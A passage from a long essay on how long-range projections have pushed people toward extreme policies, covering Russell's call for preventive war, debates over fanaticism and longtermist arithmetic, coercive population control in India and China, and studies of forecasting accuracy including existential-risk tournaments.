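Some Americans wanted to go further than Russell. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. John von Neumann, who urged patience in print in 1955, reportedly said of the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Life magazine printed the remark in 1957, after his death. Blitz observes that the remark set no condition the Soviet Union could meet to avoid attack. Perkins adds that between 1946 and 1950 the Pentagon drew up secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks, including BROILER and TROJAN. The existence of these plans does not show that anyone intended to carry them out.

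The US government had already rejected preventive war. NSC-68, the April 1950 document that set out American strategy for the Cold War, warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". It also said that such a victory would probably not help, because many people in allied countries would consider the war unjust and a satisfactory international order would be hard to build afterwards.

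The American diplomat George Kennan had earlier challenged the idea of a closing window. He argued that Soviet leaders were in no hurry because they believed history was on their side, so the West could contain them patiently. He also warned that public threats could leave them unable to back down without losing face. Blitz regrets that Russell never answered this argument against both the deadline and the ultimatum.

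Other people drew a peaceful but equally sweeping conclusion from the bomb. Albert Einstein wanted to invite the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it declined, to start without it and let it join later. American campaigners founded the United World Federalists in 1947 to seek a world federation with power to enforce peace. The movement lost most of its momentum after the Korean War began in 1950. Its members shared much of Russell's projection, but most wanted nations to join by consent.

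Russell wanted a world government long before the atomic bomb existed. Lippincott, in *Russell's leviathan*, traces the idea to 1916, when Russell was already calling for an international force strong enough to overwhelm any nation. Lippincott finds the model in Thomas Hobbes, who argued in the seventeenth century that only an overwhelming power could keep people from fighting one another. Russell expected that one dominant nation would probably have to create this government. His projection of nuclear war added a deadline to this extreme goal and, for a few years, gave him a means of meeting it. This supports a weaker version of the claim that long-range projections drive people to extremes, namely that such projections can make someone willing to use force for an aim he already had.

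### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The lowest thresholds raise a different problem. At one in 100 million, a tiny chance of losing 10¹⁶ future lives outweighs the certain deaths of 100 million people. Philosophers call the underlying principle "fanaticism". Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it roughly as the view that for any guaranteed benefit and any probability, however small, some prize is so large that the small chance of winning it is better than the guarantee. Jeffrey Sanford Russell, in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021), gives the corresponding principle for disasters, that people should make large sacrifices to lower a tiny chance of a sufficiently extreme one.

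Wilkinson describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with perhaps one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. If every extra life adds the same amount of value, the research has the higher expected value. Most people find it absurd to choose the research. They can avoid having to choose it by ignoring very small probabilities or by capping the value of any outcome.

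Both remedies have drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with a story about a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and its holder dies that night.

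Anyone who thinks the final ticket is worse than the original must either say that some trade along the way was bad, even though it offered a vastly larger prize for almost no extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B, and B than C, then A is better than C. A ceiling on value would explain why a trade was bad. But, oddly, it could also make the right choice today depend on how many people lived well in ancient Egypt, because each additional good life would add less value as the total grew.

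Nobody has a comfortable answer to this paradox, but it would not have helped Russell's critics much, because he did not rely on tiny probabilities. In the early 1950s he put the odds of another world war at six to four, and someone who ignored any probability below 1% could still have accepted his argument. The objection to fanaticism applies to people who think a disaster is very unlikely but still demand drastic action because so many future lives are at stake.

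### Whether the effects would last

Even if an action prevents an extinction, its benefits may not last for a billion years. Tarsney (2023) models this difficulty in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on research to prevent a pandemic that could end civilisation. Later events, such as another disaster that destroys civilisation anyway, may cancel the difference that the research makes.

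Small yearly risks compound over time, which makes a catastrophe look inevitable but also makes the benefits of preventing one less likely to last. If the chance of an event that erases those benefits is one in 1,000 each year, they have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, but less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000.

Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks strong if people simply maximise expected value and are willing to act on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs ("fanaticism"). On some plausible views about the world, however, the case depends heavily on those probabilities. A person who rejects fanaticism would then also need to show, for example, that civilisation will become very stable.

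### Why a higher risk need not make prevention more valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad reached a more surprising result with a simple model. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, assumes that every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Let W be the expected value of the future, counting this century only if humanity survives it. Humanity survives the century with probability 1 − r, and then has the value of that century plus a future that is again worth W. So

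W = (1 − r)(v + W), which gives W = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only 4v. If the risk is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century goes up by fr. Surviving it is worth v + W, which works out to v/r. The value of the cut is therefore

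fr × v/r = fv.

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and even removing it entirely is worth only one century. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can also expect a shorter future afterwards, and the two effects exactly offset each other.

This greatly changes the calculation with 10¹⁶ lives. Suppose there are 10 billion lives in each century and the risk is 20% in every century. Surviving this century is then worth 50 billion lives, and an action that costs 100 million lives breaks even if it lowers this century's risk by 0.2 percentage points. With 10¹⁶ lives, a reduction of one in 100 million was enough. The new threshold is still low, so the result does not rule out drastic action, but people who believe the risk will stay high cannot also count on a billion years of future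 lives.

A summary of Thorstad's *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* points out that if an action adds one in 100 million to humanity's chance of lasting a billion years, the resulting chance must be at least one in 100 million. For the chance to be that high, the risk of extinction would have to average less than about two in a million per century. So someone who claims that an action would have this effect must already think that almost every future century will be extremely safe.

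Relaxing the assumptions raises the benefit less than one might expect. If people could cut the risk in every future century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, the benefit would be only five-ninths of v. If each century were more valuable than the last, with the tenth worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v.

### The hope of a safer period

Defenders of large sacrifices have a better answer, which is that the risk may be high now but fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous period the time of perils. Thorstad calculates what a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth if the risk is 20% a century during the period and much lower afterwards:

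| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 5 centuries | Danger lasts 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 3v |

The value becomes very large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad objects that they say little about how wisdom would reduce the risk so quickly. He takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In it, richer societies care less about extra consumption and spend more on safety. But the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most people who fear extinction worry about new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, even though each country has an incentive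 to let others pay.

A commenter on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum version of Thorstad's argument, replied that engineers routinely reduce the chance of failure by factors of more than 2,000, enough to bring a 20% risk down to 0.01%. This is a fair answer to anyone who finds so large a reduction implausible. But engineers usually achieve such reductions by watching many machines fail and correcting the design, which can't be done with human extinction because no one would be left to learn from it.

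Russell's ultimatum depended on the same hope. He thought the world might emerge from one short war with a single government, and in 1948 he suggested the Russians could be re-educated within about thirty years. If that government had lasted and kept the peace, a terrible war might have led to many centuries of safety. If it had broken up after a generation, the survivors would have fought the war and still faced rival states that knew how to build the bomb.

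## When a projected trend became policy: population control

No government carried out Russell's ultimatum, but India and China coerced millions of their own citizens to slow population growth, and officials justified this partly with projections. Indian doctors sterilised more than 10 million people in two years, many of them under pressure, and China limited most couples to one child for 35 years. The most frightening projections of the period assumed that people would keep having children at the same rate for a century or more.

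### Holding behaviour fixed

A fixed-behaviour projection assumes that people will keep doing something, such as having children, at the current rate. This is fairly safe over five years because habits change slowly, but over a century it means assuming that nobody will respond to crowding, prices, schooling or new contraceptives.

The mistake is hard to detect early on. Suppose a country has 10 million people. Its population might grow by about 3% a year forever, or it might start at nearly the same rate and slow down as it approaches a ceiling of 1 billion. After t years, the population in millions would be

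10 × e^(0.03t) if growth never slows, and

1,000 / (1 + 99 × e^(−0.03t)) if it levels off.

| Years from now | Growth never slows (millions) | Growth levels off (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21.2 | 20.9 |
| 50 | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| 100 | 201 | 169 |
| 150 | 900 | 476 |
| 200 | 4,034 | 803 |

The two populations differ by about 3% after 50 years, a gap that a poor census could easily miss, but after 200 years one is five times as large as the other. The ceiling is also hard to estimate from early figures. If it were 10 billion instead of 1 billion, the population after 50 years would be 44.7 million.

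In 1960 the engineer Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a half-joking article in *Science* that fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve rose to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. It was fairly accurate for decades, giving about 6.9 billion people for 2000, when the actual population was a little over 6 billion. The population on that date in 2026 was about 8.3 billion.

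Everyone in the debate knew that population growth would have to stop eventually, but they disagreed about what would stop it. It could level off because couples chose smaller families or because their children starved, and the curve would have the same shape either way.

### Malthus, Ehrlich and The Limits to Growth

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, while food production can at best rise by the same fixed amount in each such period. At those rates, after two centuries the population would be 256 times as large and the food supply only nine times as large. Malthus used this calculation to argue that something must always be holding numbers down, much of it misery caused by famine, disease or war, but also delayed marriage. He did not predict that the gap would actually occur.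 He concluded that poor relief encouraged the poor to have children they could not feed, and proposed to abolish it.

Malthus underestimated how far people already adjusted their behaviour. According to 9DASHLINE's *China's population prospects*, historians found in the 1990s that he was wrong about married couples in China, who had fewer children than they could have. Poor couples had fewer than rich ones, and births fell in bad times.

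In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich made the much more definite forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, whatever crash programmes anyone began. He had no formal model, and relied on imagined scenarios and on comparing the growth of population with that of food production. The world's population was then growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double every 35 years. Ehrlich calculated that 900 years of such growth would put about 100 people on every square yard of the earth's surface, but he used this only to show that growth had to end. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed millions of people in the 1970s, but not the hundreds of millions he had forecast.

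The forecast led Ehrlich to some extreme positions. He favoured ending food aid to countries that he thought were beyond saving, including India. This conclusion depended on the forecast, because if famine was coming regardless, food aid would only postpone it. He also thought the United States should have pressed India to adopt a proposal for compulsory sterilisation of men with several children, which he called "coercion in a good cause". But a taxi ride in Delhi influenced him too. *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, an excerpt from the historian Gyan Prakash's history of India's Emergency, quotes the opening of Ehrlich's book, where he wrote that he had long understood the population explosion intellectually, but came to understand it emotionally in a taxi on "one stinking hot night in Delhi".

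*The Limits to Growth* (1972) based its projections on a computer model, World3. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the book for the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists, officials and scientists. World3 linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources, so that a change in one affected the others. Birth rates in the model fell as people became richer, so behaviour could change, but the relationships between the variables were fixed. In the standard run, resources ran short, industry declined, and population collapsed before 2100.

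The researchers said only that collapse would follow if present trends continued, and that people could change those trends. But the changes they modelled were drastic. In one stable scenario, births equalled deaths from 1975 and industry stopped expanding in 1990. When they delayed such policies until 2000, shortages came anyway, so their model also implied that there was limited time to act. In the standard run, population peaks toward the middle of this century, so it is too early to say that the projected collapse failed to occur.

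### India

India had an official family planning programme long before Ehrlich's book. Prakash describes how it became coercive over about twenty years. The government opened clinics in the 1950s, then sent staff out to find patients, and then set up vasectomy camps with a carnival atmosphere to build group pressure. In 1966 it began paying states 30 rupees for each vasectomy, to divide as they liked among patients, staff and recruiters. Famine in Bihar in 1966 and 1967 drove poor people to the camps for the money.

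American officials and foundations encouraged all this, and President Lyndon Johnson used food aid as leverage. In 1970 the Ford Foundation, which had advised the Indian programme for years, warned that a projected 130 million more people in a decade would crush the economy. Its report raised the possibility of compulsory sterilisation and said that "the urgency of the problem may well warrant action along these lines." The projection was close, as India's censuses show an increase of about 135 million between 1971 and 1981, but this growth did not crush the economy as the foundation's staff had expected.

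In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties, and her son Sanjay took up sterilisation as a personal cause. Officials now had sterilisation targets and few people to restrain them. *Data on Sterilization* (2025), from India's Ministry of Home Affairs, gives the findings of a later commission of inquiry. The states carried out 2.62 million sterilisations in 1975–76 and 8.13 million in 1976–77, when the target was 4.26 million. Madhya Pradesh had a target of 267,500 and reported just over a million. The Luminary, a postgraduate magazine at Lancaster University, quotes a Reuters dispatch that called the targets "something of a national game" between states. The commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to the operations, and 548 complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

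The projections were only part of the cause. Prakash also finds contempt for the poor among the Indian elite, including a planning committee that worried in 1940 about the "gradual predominance of inferior social strata". India reached its extreme policy gradually, through a series of limited measures. When each one disappointed, officials concluded that they needed to push harder. Moving in small steps does not prevent an extreme policy if officials change only how hard they push and never reconsider the goal.

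### China and the missile scientist

China's programme was more directly connected to a long-range projection. Song Jian, a leading missile scientist, used computers and control theory to calculate how different birth rates would change China's population over a century. In late 1979 he began showing officials the results. One was that China would have 4.26 billion people by 2080 if women went on having three children each, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Kanebridge News.

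The size of this number depends almost entirely on the assumed birth rate and the time span. About 2.1 births per woman keep a population steady when few children die. At three births, each generation is about 43% larger than the one before, so the population roughly quadruples in four generations, or about a century. At 2.5 births it would only double, and at 1.5 it would fall by about three-quarters. These figures ignore the extra growth from a young starting population. In *Is Demography Just a Numerical Exercise?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2018) call three births for 100 years "implausible". Holding the rate fixed was especially odd for China, where women had been having nearly six children each only ten years earlier.

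In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that Song adopted and boldly altered the Club of Rome's ideas, then persuaded China's leaders that one child for nearly every couple was "the only way out". Defence scientists had great prestige after the Cultural Revolution, whereas the authorities had persecuted social scientists. In *From Birth Control to Pronatalism* (2026), Guo, Yi and Zhang say that the computer projections overwhelmed the social scientists' more cautious arguments at a 1979 conference in Chengdu. In September 1980 the Communist Party announced the one-child policy in an open letter to its members.

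*Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (2022), a post on the blog The Seneca Effect, disputes the connection to the Club of Rome. It correctly notes that Song built nothing like World3 and could have extended his population trends with pencil and paper. It also doubts that Song picked up Western ideas at a 1978 congress in Helsinki. But the Dutch mathematician Geert Jan Olsder told the Wall Street Journal that he met Song in the Netherlands in 1975 and again in Finland in 1978, and told him how warnings about finite resources had inspired mathematical work on birth rates.

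The timing is a bigger problem for Greenhalgh's account. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) notes that Chinese leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, because they wanted income per person to grow faster. Wikipedia's article *One-child policy* quotes scholars who conclude that the idea "came from leaders within the Party, not from scientists". Liang Zhongtang, a critic of the policy who attended the Chengdu discussions, also rejects the claim that Song was its main architect. Olsder himself thinks China would have adopted some population policy anyway, perhaps a little later. It seems most likely that the leaders already wanted a stricter limit, and that Song's projection made the strictest one look scientific and unavoidable. Similarly, Russell wanted a world government before he had the bomb as a reason for it.

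### What coercion achieved

Most of the fall in China's birth rate came before the one-child policy began. Whyte and colleagues show that births per woman dropped from close to six around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade. So the emergency the policy was meant to address was already passing.

The government of the 1970s was coercive too, so the decline does not show that the problem would have solved itself. Its "later, longer, fewer" campaign imposed late marriage, long gaps between births and a limit of two or three children. Local birth planning workers recorded women's menstrual cycles and harassed those with unauthorised pregnancies until they agreed to abortions. Whyte and colleagues think this pressure was the main cause of the decline. The studies that Guo and colleagues review estimate a smaller effect, from about 30% to about half of the decline.

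The one-child policy was harsher, but at first it seems to have done little to lower fertility further. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions, yet fertility only fluctuated for most of the 1980s. Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, built a "synthetic China" from countries with similar characteristics and found that fertility would have followed a very similar path under the 1970s rules. Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on "Assessing the impact of the 'one-child policy' in China"*, objects that their choice of characteristics was subjective and led them to underestimate the effect of birth planning. Some of this dispute will probably never be settled, because nobody can observe what would have happened in China without the quotas.

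The official claim that the policy prevented 400 million births is easier to judge. A government-sponsored study drew a straight line through China's birth rates for 1950 to 1970, extended it to 1998, and counted the gap between the line and the actual births as births prevented, which came to 338 million since 1970. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980. The line put the 1998 birth rate at 28.4 per thousand people, but 16 countries with similar starting rates and no compulsory programmes averaged 22. Officials had also assumed fixed behaviour when they argued that the policy was necessary.

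The party's open letter suggested that China could adopt a different policy after 30 years, but the effects have been hard to reverse. China allowed all couples a second child from 2016 and a third from 2021, and the government now pays parents subsidies. When the policy ended, forecasters expected 14.33 million births in 2025, but Yi (2026) reports in *Can China reverse its demographic decline?* that there were only 7.92 million. Song's group wanted a population of 700 million or less by about 2080. The United Nations now projects 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024), so China may come close to Song's goal even though its government is now trying to avoid it.

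### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

The economist Julian Simon thought the forecasters had left out the most important kind of behaviour, which was how people respond to scarcity. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people find more, use less and invent substitutes. Simon therefore expected raw materials to become cheaper in the long run even as population grew, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it.

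Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted. They picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and imagined buying $200 worth of each. If the $1,000 basket cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if less, they would pay him. The world gained more than 800 million people in those ten years, and all five metals became cheaper. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

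The timing favored Simon. Metals were expensive in 1980, a recession soon cut demand, and an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that economists reran the wager over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. He would have won easily from 2000 to 2010, when Chinese industry was buying huge amounts of metal.

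The bet therefore proves little, but there is better evidence for Simon's mechanism. *The Limits to Growth* calculated in 1972 that known copper reserves would last 21 years if consumption kept growing. Known reserves are now about three times as large as they were then, because companies looked for more copper and learned to mine poorer ore. Metal prices were also an odd way to settle an argument about famine. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a second bet on 15 trends, including global temperature. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy.

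### Warnings that defeat themselves

Population growth has slowed enough that demographers expect it to end. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80% probability that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier. It projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a population of about 10.2 billion in 2100, 700 million fewer than the UN had projected ten years before. Even though these projections allow birth rates to change, they shifted by hundreds of millions in a decade. Forecasts that today's very low birth rates will empty whole countries deserve the same suspicion as Song's forecasts did.

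Defenders of the old warnings argue that they proved false because people heeded them. A forecast of famine may frighten governments into funding the research that prevents it, and in that case the forecast should not be counted as a failure. Fear of hunger did help attract funding for the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice. The Rockefeller Foundation began its wheat research in Mexico in 1943, and with the Ford Foundation it set up a rice institute in the Philippines in 1960. India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Norman Borlaug, who bred the wheat, was also alarmed about population, and said on receiving the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970 that the new crops had given the world a respite of about three decades.

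This defence works for *The Limits to Growth*, whose forecast was conditional on people changing nothing, but not for Ehrlich's forecast of famine, because he said the famines would come in spite of any crash programme. If crash programmes prevented them, he was wrong about the point that made his harsher proposals seem necessary. His book also came too late to have brought about the new wheat, which Indian farmers were already growing in 1968.

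Alarm about population also led to funding for voluntary family planning, which often worked. Wang and colleagues point out that Thailand's birth rate fell about as far as China's, and more smoothly, without coercion. China's East Asian neighbours also reached very low birth rates through economic growth and voluntary programmes. Growth may explain most of that decline, but an experiment in the Matlab district of Bangladesh gives better evidence that such programmes have an effect of their own. From 1977, health workers regularly visited women in about half of the area's villages to offer contraceptives. By the mid-1990s, fertility was about 15% lower there than in the comparison villages.

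India's coercion probably made this kind of work harder. Voters threw out Indira Gandhi's government in March 1977, and the sterilisations were among their main grievances. The economist Ravi Gulhati wrote in a World Bank paper, *India's Population Policy*, that family planning had suffered "a major setback" during the Emergency, and that it would be some time before the government could try anything new.

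## How accuracy and opinion change as the horizon lengthens

The failed population forecasts are poor evidence about long-range forecasting in general, because people tend to remember the most spectacular failures. A fairer test would collect many forecasts in advance and later score them all. Few researchers have done this over decades, and most old forecasts can't be used instead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for long-range forecasts to score and found that many were too imprecise to judge. Some were precise and did well. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists one from 1980 that predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000, only a few per cent too high.

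The best-known study of expert forecasts is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock asked 284 experts for probabilities of political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. They struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, or even a simple rule that past rates would continue, and their accuracy fell as the events became more distant. The worst forecasts came from experts with extreme views and one big theory of how the world works, when they made long-range predictions in their own specialities. These findings are correlations, so they don't show that distance or extreme views caused the errors.

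### Twenty-five-year forecasts of bombs and borders

Tetlock also asked two small groups for longer-range forecasts, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024).

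The main score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Over 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation scored about 0.05. A forecaster who ruled out any new nuclear powers would have scored about 0.12, because India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested weapons. When the specialists gave a country more than an even chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters.

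Border changes were harder to forecast than the spread of nuclear weapons. Specialists did no better than non-specialists, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast. After 25 years the average score was about 0.15 (lower is better), still better than the 0.23 a forecaster would have got by predicting no changes. The group overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons but, if anything, underestimated how often borders would change, so long-range forecasts do not always err toward alarm.

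Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were tiny, that the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and that they deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to make forecasting easier. So the results count only against the strongest scepticism, that nobody can forecast politics over such periods at all. The researchers also made their own long-range projection by extending error curves from only three time spans, and estimated that forecasts of borders would become no better than answering 50% to every question after a little more than 50 years.

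### Kennedy's fear and the climate models

President Kennedy made the most famous forecast about nuclear proliferation at a press conference in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons. He said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had them. In 2026, nine do. Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful" in stopping proliferation, so the low number doesn't by itself show that he was wrong. But his fear about the 1970s, though reasonable, would have been a bad guide to 2026.

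Climate modellers have a much better record. In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed each one's publication. This meant modellers got no credit for matching temperatures already on record. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming.

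Hausfather and colleagues then separated the physics from the assumptions about human behaviour. A modeller has to assume how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit, and a wrong assumption can make the projected temperature wrong. When they compared how much warming each projection gave for a given change in these influences on the climate, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The middle scenario of James Hansen's 1988 projection overestimated the warming by about 50%, mostly because people later emitted less methane and fewer of the gases that damage the ozone layer than he had assumed.

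The record of global temperature projections is a serious problem for the claim that long projections are usually wrong. Some processes follow stable physical laws, so people can project them decades ahead with useful accuracy. But a forecast of the harm from climate change must predict temperature, the effects of warming on societies, and how societies will respond, and this record tests only the first. The forecast's accuracy depends on the least accurate of the three predictions.

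### Forecasts of nuclear war

In 1997 Tetlock also asked his 34 forecasters to estimate the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. The table shows their average answers and the constant yearly risk that would produce each one.

| Years ahead | Proliferation specialists | Implied yearly risk | Other forecasters | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
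| 10 | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The specialists' answers are close to what a constant risk of half a percent a year would give. The other forecasters gave a much higher figure for ten years, but their figure for a century is well below the 75% this implies if the risk stays constant. They may have expected the world to become safer, or they may not have adjusted enough for the longer period. The forecasts of proliferation and borders support the second explanation. When people gave a country at least a 10% chance of change within five years, their figures for longer periods mostly rose by less than compounding requires. So a longer horizon does not automatically lead people to give alarming numbers, and many seem to do so only when someone like Hellman compounds the risk for them.

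Another result fits the causal claim better. Forecasters who considered nuclear deterrence fragile gave higher chances of nuclear war, and this link was stronger for longer-range forecasts. The correlation was 0.55 for the ten-year forecasts and 0.77 for the hundred-year ones, so opinions about deterrence accounted for about 30% of the variation at ten years and 59% at a hundred. This may be because people rely more on a general theory when they have less evidence. But the answer scale could also be partly responsible, because it went up in steps of ten percentage points and left most of the short-range answers at 0% or 10%.

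The forecasters who trusted deterrence scored better up to 2022, but only because no nuclear war happened. One nuclear attack would have reversed the ranking. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the yearly risk in those 25 years was almost nothing, or was 5% and the world was lucky.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament on threats to humanity this century. The 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions that resolve within about two years. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could earn money by persuading others.

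The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports the results. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at about 3%. People who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others, which suggests that a general outlook affected all their answers.

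Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. Some blamed the format, in which they argued in slow comment threads and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. Participants often lost interest, and about half of the experts dropped out. The experts were also not a neutral sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on these risks.

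These estimates may depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such risks or about probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect could matter a great deal. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such forecasts mislead policymakers because a number looks more rigorous than the judgement behind it. Still, a government that ignores the forecasts is also acting on a judgement about the risk, usually without stating it.

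Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer an explanation that comes close to the claim that long-range projections lead to extreme positions. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried the others were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence to confirm their views, and do so more freely when they are less likely to be proved wrong soon.

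This may be right, but the pattern has a more innocent explanation. Someone who expects dangerous machines to arrive in 2045 has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024. The most and least worried participants agreed well on 45 shorter-range indicators, as one would expect if they disagreed about what happens after machines become much more capable. The lack of early feedback also protects people who worry too little, since a superforecaster who wrongly puts the risk at 0.38% will not be shown to be wrong any sooner than an expert who wrongly puts it at 3%.

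The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July of that year. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

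Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters generally failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend.

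The people who were most accurate on these questions did not agree about the risks to 2100, so others cannot simply defer to them. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk were all close to zero. The superforecasters' errors on AI are a reason to distrust their expectation of slow progress, but are weak evidence about whether capable machines would kill everyone. More of the questions will resolve in 2030.

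### Pairing the worried with the sceptical

People in the tournament may simply not have listened to one another, so the institute ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The worried participants were experts suggested by the study's funder and others in the effective altruism movement, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and talked on video calls, for a median of 80 hours among the sceptics and 31 among the worried participants.

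Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. From the start to the end, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among the worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Even these small changes were partly due to outside events. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of the new attention to AI from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, a language model.

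Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. It is also fairly normal for researchers to keep their views after working with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Clark and Tetlock report that only about 34% of the scholars they asked said an adversarial collaboration had led to a change of belief, while another 41% said it was complicated.

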